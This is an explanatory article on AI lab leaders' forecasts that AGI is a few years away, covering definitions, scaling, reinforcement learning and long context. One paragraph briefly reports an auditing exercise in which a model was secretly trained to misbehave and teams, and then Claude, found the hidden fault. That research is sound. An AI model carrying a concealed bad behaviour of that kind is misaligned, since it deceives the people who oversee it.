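# Forecasts by AI lab insiders that AGI is a few years away, and the dispute over whether longer context and better performance will be enough

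## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This definition follows *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Rival definitions go back at least to 1997, and much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about how to define it. Since early 2025, the heads of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all said that AGI is probably a few years away. Some people at these companies make the stronger claim that the methods they already use will produce AGI, given more training, longer context and a few further advances.

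In full, the claim has four premises:

1. Current models already generalise, meaning that they can do tasks nobody trained them on.
2. More training keeps improving them, at a fairly predictable rate.
3. Longer context, meaning more material that a model can take in at once, lets it learn a job while doing it.
4. The few gaps that remain will close within years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended all four in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

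### How a model learns

The models are large language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. "House" is normally one token, while a rare word such as "defenestration" takes several. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training changes those weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly towards a better guess. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a 40% chance, the adjustment raises that chance a little. This happens over trillions of pieces of data, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026.

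Amodei's case for generalisation starts with two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad range of web pages and developed abilities that nobody had set out to teach it. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by in effect performing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

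Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, and the training program adjusts the weights towards the attempts that score well. For example, the model reasons through a maths puzzle with a known answer, and if it answers correctly, training makes similar reasoning more likely. Companies began RL with maths contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Amodei thinks this breadth will produce generalisation, as it did in pretraining. Patel was not convinced. He asked why anyone would build practice environments to teach models individual office programs if models could learn while working, as people do.

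Amodei told Patel that scores on maths contests are "log-linear" in the length of RL training, and that Anthropic sees the same across a wide variety of tasks. This means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If ten times the training lifts a score from 40 to 55, reaching 70 takes a hundred times the original amount. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the broader claim that, with more computing and more training tasks, systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This excludes skills that nobody can score well, which may make up much of a real job.

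### Learning in context, and learning that lasts

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can still use the text it is given, up to the limit of its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much, which fits Amodei's description of a million tokens as "days of human learning".

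In-context learning means that a model adapts to material in that window without any change to its weights. The list of house prices is a small example. A more useful one is a coding model that reads a company's whole codebase and then works within it. Amodei says a new engineer might need six months to understand the same code, whereas the model "just did it in the context". He regards making windows even longer as an engineering problem, mostly of storing and moving the intermediate results for every token.

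Continual learning means that a system keeps what it learns after deployment and builds on it. Patel's example is his video editors, who learn his taste and his audience's over several months. He has tried using language models for related work, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rates them at about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could do the editors' job by reading the past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and by questioning the staff. He also sees "a good chance" that researchers will solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

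These replies differ in how much the forecast depends on each premise. If context is enough, continual learning would help but isn't necessary; otherwise, the forecast depends on an advance that nobody had publicly demonstrated when Amodei spoke. He describes in-context learning as like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term".

Almost every argument about dates also refers to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to 80,000 Hours, at a 50% success rate GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds, GPT-4 a few minutes, and the best models of September 2026 more than 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, the last figure falls to about three hours. The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025) advertises agents that stay coherent through 30-hour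 coding sessions, but those 30 hours are how long the model itself runs, so they should not go on the same chart as time horizons.

### Which premises insiders hold

Amodei said he did not know for sure whether the premise about context is true. He said broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough", and that he expected them to deliver at least a large fraction of what he forecasts.

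Others go further. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, agrees with the title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, which would mean that only development work remains between today's models and AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is settled and that "it is going to go to AGI."

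In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) also reports an April interview in which he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. The article adds that assistants lose track of important information even with large context windows. Hassabis seems to expect these problems to be solved without believing that longer context has solved them, so a short forecast is poor evidence of what the forecaster thinks about existing methods.

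Views also change with results. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel (2025) that RL on language models had finally worked, though conclusively only in competitive programming and maths. He distinguished how intellectually difficult a task is from how long it takes, and said that nobody had yet shown agents, models that take many steps towards a goal, working for long periods. By October he was suggesting that models might reach human-level performance on most computer-based tasks within two or three years.

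### Three definitions of AGI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a January 2025 interview that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarises. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes how common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. Those definitions now cover roughly the work a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Three definitions of this narrower kind underlie much of the current dispute.

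Amodei's definition requires the most raw ability. He prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It must also work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, use a computer as a remote worker does, and run as millions of copies.

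Another definition of AGI is an agent that can pursue any objective coherently over long periods. The essay *Real AGI* describes an autonomous entity with explicit goals, flexible strategies and the ability to set itself new subgoals. Staying coherent is hard because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error; at 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger says current systems fall short partly because they don't stay as coherent as people over long periods.

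*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, gives the definition closest to a labour-market test. It requires AI to perform at the level of strong professionals in each occupation and to meet a condition on price.

| | Country of geniuses | Coherent long-running agent | Better than strong professionals |
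|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | No fixed level | Above the 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Independence | Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Pursues goals over long periods and sets its own subgoals | Whatever the occupations demand |
| Scale | Millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | No requirement | No requirement |
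| Price and availability | No requirement | No requirement | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

A single system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, an agent that runs a small online business for a year without help, at the level of an average employee, would meet the persistence definition but neither of the others. Sequoia Capital's *2026* follows this reasoning when it calls long-horizon agents "functionally AGI" and declares AGI to be "here, now". Amodei told Patel, also in 2026, that a country of geniuses very clearly did not exist yet, and both claims could be true because they use different definitions.

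A system that beat nine in ten accountants, lawyers and physicists at their own work would meet the professional standard but still fall short of a Nobel laureate. A laureate-level system that a lab kept for internal use, or that cost twenty times a human salary to run, could fit Amodei's description but not the survey's. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a different standard, Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity by itself.

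Amodei's definition covers both proving theorems and writing novels, so an AI system could meet one part and not the other. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same post calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That judgement is open to dispute, since 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times test from March 2026 in which most people preferred AI prose to that of Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. The test doesn't show, however, that AI can write a whole novel.

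### What a forecast has to state

The forecast "AGI in three to five years" doesn't specify what counts as AGI. In September 2026 both Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. A written definition helps only if it captures what people care about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a system could meet the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also found that individuals often use different definitions at different times, so an apparent change in someone's forecast may partly reflect a change in their definition.

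The phrase also doesn't specify a probability. Someone who says "three years" could mean that AGI is possible by then, as likely as not, or nearly certain. Amodei gave Patel roughly even odds on one to three years and 90% on ten, so quoting only the nearer date makes him sound more confident than he was. Anthropic's official position, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines, includes a definition and a date (late 2026 or early 2027) but no probability beyond the statement that the company "expects" it.

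The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is an example of a complete forecast. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI as defined above exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. It is easy to overlook that these dates are conditional. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though panel medians do not multiply exactly.

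### The date in the lab and the date in the economy

A forecast can also refer either to when a capability first exists inside a company or to when it changes how the economy works. Amodei, who separates the two, told Patel that a country of geniuses could exist within one to two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or at a stretch five. He is much more willing to name a date for the capability than to risk the company on a date for the revenue, because data centres take a year or two to build and Anthropic has to order computing long before it knows its income. If it bought a trillion dollars' worth a year on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold, being wrong by one year would bankrupt it.

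Amodei attributes the delay to factors other than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials have to follow rules. He also gave Patel more ordinary causes. A large firm has to take a new coding tool through legal review, security checks and a rollout to thousands of developers, while a start-up can install it right away.

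Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that firms constantly hire people, even though hiring is slow and risky, because people are useful. An AI that matched a good employee should be easier to bring in, since it could read a company's entire message history in minutes and its owner could copy a proven one at will. On this view, slow adoption suggests that AI lacks the capability. 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It argues that even without any delay in adoption, AI's unreliability on long, messy projects is enough to explain why it cannot yet do most jobs.

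The professional standard falls between the two dates because it requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. A forecaster using that standard should therefore name a later year than one using Amodei's, even for the same underlying system. If office employment has changed little by 2029, that alone will not show whether the capability forecasts failed. Patel's comparison with new hires suggests a more direct test, in which a model gets the same access and the same six months as a new employee, and the manager then says which one they would rather keep.

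## Who has forecast AGI within a few years, and when

Most of the recent forecasts by lab insiders that give a date put AGI between 2027 and 2030. The table lists the main forecasts whose dates had not passed by early December 2026, including older ones by the same people. The implied years are the date of the statement plus the number of years the speaker named.

| Speaker and lab | Date | Forecast | What would count | Probability | Implied years | Still missing, in the speaker's view |
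|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2010 | 20 years, as Hassabis recalls it | Not stated | None | 2030 | Not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2024 | About ten years | Reasons as well as people do | None | 2034 | Planning, acting, better memory, tool use |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost all people at almost everything | "Relatively confident" | 2027–2028 | Not stated |
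| Hassabis | January 2025 | Three to five years | All human cognitive abilities | "Probably" | 2028–2030 | Reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency, invention |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | October 2025 | Two to three years | Human level on most computer-based tasks | None | 2027–2028 | Agents that work for long periods (his view in May 2025) |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | Five to ten years | All human cognitive abilities | None | 2030–2035 | One or two major breakthroughs |
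| Amodei | February 2026 | One to three years; within ten years | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 50%; 90% | 2027–2029; by 2036 | Reliable computer use; some doubt about work that is hard to check |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "In the singularity now" | Not stated | None | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI (company target) | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AI research only | A target, so none | 2028 | Not stated |
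| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | All human cognitive abilities | None | 2028–2029 | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning (his list in April 2026) |
| Tao Lin, Anthropic | November 2026 | About 1.3 years | As good as the best expert in almost every field | None | End of 2027 | Robots, for physical work |

Only one row has numerical probabilities, and the years are hard to compare because the definitions differ.

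### Amodei's dates

Amodei made his January 2025 forecast in a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos, and he was less definite than "two to three years" suggests. He said "I don't know if it'll be 2027" and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer" (The Express Tribune, 2025). The Decoder reports that he was "relatively confident" about the next two or three years. He said that until recently he had not been certain AI could surpass people at all, but that he was now much less uncertain.

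He had previously forecast an earlier date. In February 2026 he told Patel that *Machines of Loving Grace* had put the country of geniuses in "2026, maybe 2027". He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. In January, at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, had asked him whether he stood by a similar forecast, that a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he replied that it would not be "that far off". He said he could easily see it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

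Amodei reached the 90% he gave Patel for ten years by subtracting 5% for upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another 5% for tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same conversation, when Patel asked about replacing his video editor, Amodei put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%". His 50% is even less precise, because he attached it to "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years. That could mean by early 2028 or by early 2029, and the earlier date would make it a noticeably bolder forecast.

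Amodei's forecasts also seem to assume that nobody slows down on purpose. In a January 2026 passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he says AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". By September he was arguing that it should not continue at full speed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. In a post on 25 November, he conceded that it may be necessary to limit how far AI systems design their own successors. He did not say where the limit should be, and the account in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain" à l'IA* (2026) mentions no new date for AGI.

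### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. He is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chair of the lab, under a change that became public in August 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He has given more dates for AGI than anyone else in the table, and they are inconsistent.

In May 2023 Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). In October 2024 he said it was still a decade off (Varanasi, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen to move*). Three months later the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether it was a couple of years away, and he answered "probably three to five" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

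Hassabis then lengthened his forecast. In mid-2025 he said there was perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, in an interview reported by Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. In December, on stage for Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said five to ten years without giving a percentage.

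Hassabis's forecast shortened again during 2026. In April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In May he told Axios, for *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he still broadly expected 2030 but now thought 2029 possible. The October figure of two to three years comes from a profile in The Wall Street Journal Magazine, which described his previous estimate as three to five years. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite longer estimates from early 2026, so how far his forecast has moved depends on which earlier statement is used for comparison.

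Hassabis gave two different forecasts at the same Davos meeting in January 2026. On stage with Amodei, he kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In a live recording with Kantrowitz, he said five to ten years, but for a stricter definition of AGI. It required the creativity to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical intelligence, such as the bodily control of an elite athlete. In June, the AI critic Gary Marcus compared this second forecast with "2030 plus or minus a year", which Hassabis had just given at Stanford. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus agreed with the longer forecast and predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade.

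Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed much less than his dates. It included memory and planning in October 2024 and January 2025, and still did in April 2026, along with consistency and continual learning. So the shorter forecast of October 2026 doesn't seem to come from removing abilities from the list. When he told Axios in May that AGI could be four years away or less, he attributed that earlier forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of agents.

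Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory or "longer context windows". He then corrected the last to more efficient windows, which would store only what matters, as he says the brain does. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, but he thinks something may still have to be invented, whereas Amodei regards longer context as an engineering problem.

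He has also admitted to choosing words for effect, telling Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He had just said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", a phrase he used again in the talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up in June. He didn't say that he had adjusted his forecast year for effect.

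### OpenAI, Legg and Lin

Altman's best-known statements contain no year. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying in January 2025 that he was "confident we know how to build AGI" and in July 2026 that he was already living in the singularity. In an exchange that Marcus reproduces, Kantrowitz recalls Altman wishing everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by AGI" and were moving towards superintelligence. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Altman considers AGI already reached, which leaves no forecast to test. Hassabis replied to Kantrowitz that AGI should not become a marketing term.

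OpenAI has set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and repeated it in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). A company can set a target it gives only modest odds of meeting. This one also covers a single occupation, so it bears on AGI mainly if automated research then speeds up everything else.

The Decoder reports that Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast that Legg, with whom he co-founded DeepMind, predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years. Hassabis added, "I think we're pretty much on track". His account is weaker evidence than a document from 2010 would be, because he was recalling the prediction 16 years later and has a stake in its having been right.

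The most aggressive recent forecast comes from Tao Lin, who works on the Anthropic team that blocks harmful requests to Claude. In an interview published in November 2026 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, he predicted "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or roughly the end of 2027. Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes him defining this as AI that is "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field", with programming, filmmaking and politics as examples. The forecast is his own, not Anthropic's, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

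Counting 1.3 years from November gives about March 2028. The end of 2027 fits better if Palisade recorded the interview around September, though Lin may have been speaking loosely. Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a quedar sin trabajo para siempre* (2026) reports that he said no when asked whether everyone would be out of work within 15 months, because there were not enough robots for physical work. He did expect that within a year people would be able to leave an AI alone to keep building smarter ones.

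Lin also wants companies to slow AI research to about a quarter of its current pace. If progress depended only on that pace, his 1.3 years would become 5.2, and the date would move to around the start of 2032. Lin did not make this calculation, but it shows how much these forecasts depend on the pace companies choose, which some of the forecasters are asking them to reduce.

The other prominent statements in November were about who should be in control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving* on 22 November. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) describes his argument against handing society over to AI but reports no date for when superintelligence will arrive.

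### Does the date keep moving away?

A reader of Marcus's post compared AGI to nuclear fusion, always five to ten years off. To test this for a forecaster who has given several dates, one can add the stated number of years to the date of each statement, take the midpoint of any range, and compare the resulting dates. They move a year later for every year that passes if the forecaster always says "five years", and don't move if the forecaster sticks to one calendar date.

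| Speaker | First statement (midpoint) | Later statement (midpoint) | Time between | Shift in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 (July 2027) | February 2026 (February 2028) | 13 months | 7 months later |
| Hassabis | October 2024 (October 2034) | January 2025 (January 2029) | 3 months | 5 years 9 months earlier |
| Hassabis | January 2025 (January 2029) | December 2025 (June 2033) | 11 months | 4 years 5 months later |
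| Hassabis | December 2025 (June 2033) | October 2026 (April 2029) | 10 months | 4 years 2 months earlier |
| Hassabis | January 2025 (January 2029) | October 2026 (April 2029) | 21 months | 3 months later |

Amodei's forecast moved later by roughly one month for every two that passed. The near end of his range moved one month, from January to February 2027, while the far end moved 13 months, from January 2028 to February 2029. The shift is larger, about 13 months in 16, if measured from the "2026, maybe 2027" in his 2024 essay. His stated confidence may also have fallen, from "relatively confident" to 50/50, although he was describing somewhat different systems in the two statements.

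Hassabis's record does not fit the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. How far his predicted date has moved, and in which direction, depends on the endpoints chosen. Measured from October 2024, the date has come more than five years closer. Measured from January 2025, it has hardly changed, but if the comparison stops in December 2025, it recedes by more than four years for each year that passes. Two answers he gave at the same Davos meeting help show how much of this is noise. One was the end of 2030 and the other was five to ten years, the midpoint of which is about two and a half years from the first.

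Even a clean result would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The median wait is then about three years, because the chance of three years passing without AGI is 0.8³, or 51%. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait is still about three years, so the forecast date moves back a year even though the forecaster has made no mistake. This explanation becomes less plausible as years pass, since on the same view ten years without AGI had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Two years of statements from Amodei and Hassabis are far too few to rule it out. An unchanged date isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a forecaster can stubbornly keep a wrong date.

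A better test would be to ask the same person the same question every year, with one definition of AGI and a stated probability. None of the insiders in the table has made forecasts this way.

### Insiders who expect longer, or are unsure

Some people with similar experience give later dates. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. The next month, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. That range, 2030 to 2045, overlaps with Hassabis's forecasts at its early end but extends well beyond Amodei's ten years.

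Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave a range of outcomes rather than a date. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), which he published a week before joining Anthropic, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models beat human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if they were only cheaper and somewhat better in five years, and he expected something in between.

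His reasons come partly from his own record. Between about 2018 and 2021 he regarded language models as toys, even as several models he now considers groundbreaking came out. Language models have since passed every limit he once thought they could not. He therefore distrusts anyone who names a fundamental limit, because no physical law imposes it in the way that one prevents a tower from reaching the moon. He still believed that something would stop exponential growth, but said he had no idea what.

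Carlini uses the space programme as an example of how that could happen. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon. Someone extrapolating in the 1960s would have expected moon bases and people on Mars. Funding then fell by half within five years and never recovered. Carlini thinks AI progress could stall in the same way if it depends on spending that investors stop providing. He also said he would be more sceptical of fast progress if no paper or product showed, within a year or two, how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

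Current employees are also divided. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. He thinks the share should have been above 95%, because he considers such a discovery clearly more likely than not. About four in ten did not say they expected one, although a single discovery is a much lower bar than Amodei's "country of geniuses".

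## The case that current methods and longer context are enough

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and that progress in AI comes from a few basic inputs. He recalled listing seven, of which five are easy to state:

1. the amount of raw computing
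2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, including how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning a measure of success that keeps rewarding improvement however good the system already is

The other two concern numerical stability, which keeps the calculations from going wrong as training runs get bigger.

Predicting text is the kind of objective Amodei had in mind, because a model can nearly always predict a little better. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models before joining Anthropic, told Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* that predicting the text of scientific papers well takes an incredible amount of reasoning. RL supplies another such objective, which is to reach a goal. The goal can be as definite as solving a maths problem or as subjective as earning a high rating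 from a person.

Amodei meant the hypothesis to cover AI in general. In 2017 researchers were treating robotics, reasoning and game-playing as separate problems, and he thought the same inputs would determine progress on all of them. He says he has seen very little since then that doesn't fit. The hypothesis is hard to refute, though, because a supporter can blame almost any failure on the data or the objective. The list of inputs also omits context length and any way of learning after training. The hypothesis therefore implies that AGI won't need a fundamentally new method, but not that longer context will be enough.

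Douglas's account of how RL developed suggests that more computing helps once the method is right, which is a weaker claim than Amodei's that methods hardly matter. In May 2025 he told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, why companies had spent so little on RL while spending hundreds of millions of dollars on pretraining. He compared the decision to timing a space mission, where a ship that leaves later with better engines can arrive first. Labs wanted the right algorithm before they paid for a large run. OpenAI then used ten times as much computing for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

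### From GPT-1 to reinforcement learning

Amodei cites the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 as evidence that scale produces general ability. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of fiction, but trained GPT-2 on pages from across the web that had been linked on Reddit.

If RL repeats the pattern, as he expects, companies need only enough variety in their practice environments for the model to cope with programs it has never seen. They don't need to build an environment for every program an employee might use.

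Douglas made a similar argument about specialised models. With GPT-2, developers got much better results by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples of one job. By GPT-4, a single broadly trained model generalised better than smaller specialised ones. He expected RL to follow the same course as companies put more computing power into it, moving from models that are good mainly at the tasks they were trained on to models that are good at most things.

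Douglas also explained why RL works on language models now, when earlier RL systems stayed confined to games. Patel had asked him why language models should be any closer to AGI than AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program. Douglas answered that AlphaZero never had "the first rung" on real-world tasks. A system can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. In Go one player always wins, so there is always something to learn from. But a system that clicks at random on an airline's website will never book a flight, so it will learn nothing, however many times it tries. A pretrained model might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which gives RL something to build on.

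The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model keeps improving at the tasks it practises. Amodei cites published results from Anthropic and other companies for this, but Patel pointed out that RL has no public scaling laws, while those for pretraining cover many orders of magnitude of compute. The second is that practising some tasks makes a model better at others, and a rising score in a maths contest doesn't show that.

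The best example of transfer in the May 2025 interview came from Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic. One team at the company had secretly trained a model to behave badly, and other teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The fastest team took 90 minutes. Bricken then gave Claude the same tools for inspecting a model's internals, and it found the problem without help. Douglas noted that nobody had used RL to train Claude for this job, which draws on coding, science and an understanding of language. This is evidence of transfer, but the job is close to the coding and research that AI companies know best, so it is weak evidence that Claude's skills would transfer to accounting.

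Patel asked whether, by the end of 2026, a model could do his taxes, including searching his inbox and working out which hotel bills were business expenses. Douglas said it could if someone at a lab cared enough, and guessed that one person could solve it in a month. Patel asked whether this meant that models couldn't do things without explicit training, and Douglas replied that people make plenty of mistakes with taxes too. His first answer is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 analogy, because if RL generalised as training on web text did, tax returns shouldn't need anyone's special attention.

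A further objection is that RL may not teach models anything new. Patel cited a Tsinghua University study in which a model without the extra RL solved as many problems as the version with it, given enough attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). RL could raise its success rate on a single attempt to 95% without adding any new ability. Douglas replied that the study probably used little computing power for RL, and that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned to beat the best humans from rewards alone. Bricken thought that making good attempts more likely was valuable in itself, since real tasks offer so many possible actions.

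### Why models need so much data

Amodei accepts that there is "a genuine puzzle" in how much text models need. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more than the number of words anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Patel raised an objection based loosely on the views of Rich Sutton, an RL pioneer who had himself argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that using more computing power works better than clever design. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need so much data or so many practice environments, so companies are scaling the wrong thing.

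Amodei replies that evolution has shaped a person's brain before birth, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the trillions of training tokens are partly a substitute for evolution, and it is fairer to compare a new employee with a fully trained model that reads about the job.

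This is an analogy, and Amodei said he didn't know the full answer. Bricken suggested that size might be another explanation. He put the largest models at around two trillion parameters (weights) and the human brain at 30 to 300 trillion synapses, and larger models are known to learn from fewer examples. He said he didn't know how to convert between parameters and synapses. In the same interview, Douglas said there was no evidence yet that models learn from as few examples as people do.

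### Why context looked underrated

When Douglas and Bricken spoke to Patel in March 2024, Google had recently shown that a model could take in a million tokens or more. Douglas called long context "really underhyped" because of two results from that work. With millions of tokens from a codebase in its context, the model got better at predicting what came next by an amount that would normally require a much larger model. The model also couldn't translate any of an obscure human language at first, but when given material about the language in its context, it learned the language better than a human expert could in a couple of months.

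He concluded that long context had "basically instantly solved" onboarding. He and Bricken also described research on why reading might have some of the same effects as training. In tests on simple regression problems, a model's errors fell as it saw more examples in its context, and the improvement closely matched that of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. On this view, reading would be a temporary form of training, although the test problems were much simpler than a job.

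Douglas thought fine-tuning might eventually disappear, because a model with unlimited context could specialise itself. He said context might give a model a working memory that people lack, but that it "functionally is not the key thing towards actual reasoning".

Amodei's 2026 argument has the same structure but gives more weight to the knowledge a model gains in pretraining. He points out that a pretrained model already has more knowledge of Japanese samurai, baseball and electronic filters than he does. A model with such broad knowledge and skill has less to learn in any given job, and he thinks this breadth alone might make models better than people at everything. The model can then learn what is specific to the job in context. If a gap remains, longer context is one of several ideas for closing it, and he sees "nothing preventing longer contexts from working".

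Patel doubted this, because users report that models get worse as their context fills up. Amodei suggested this might happen because the models were trained on short contexts and then run on longer ones, in which case training at the full length would help.

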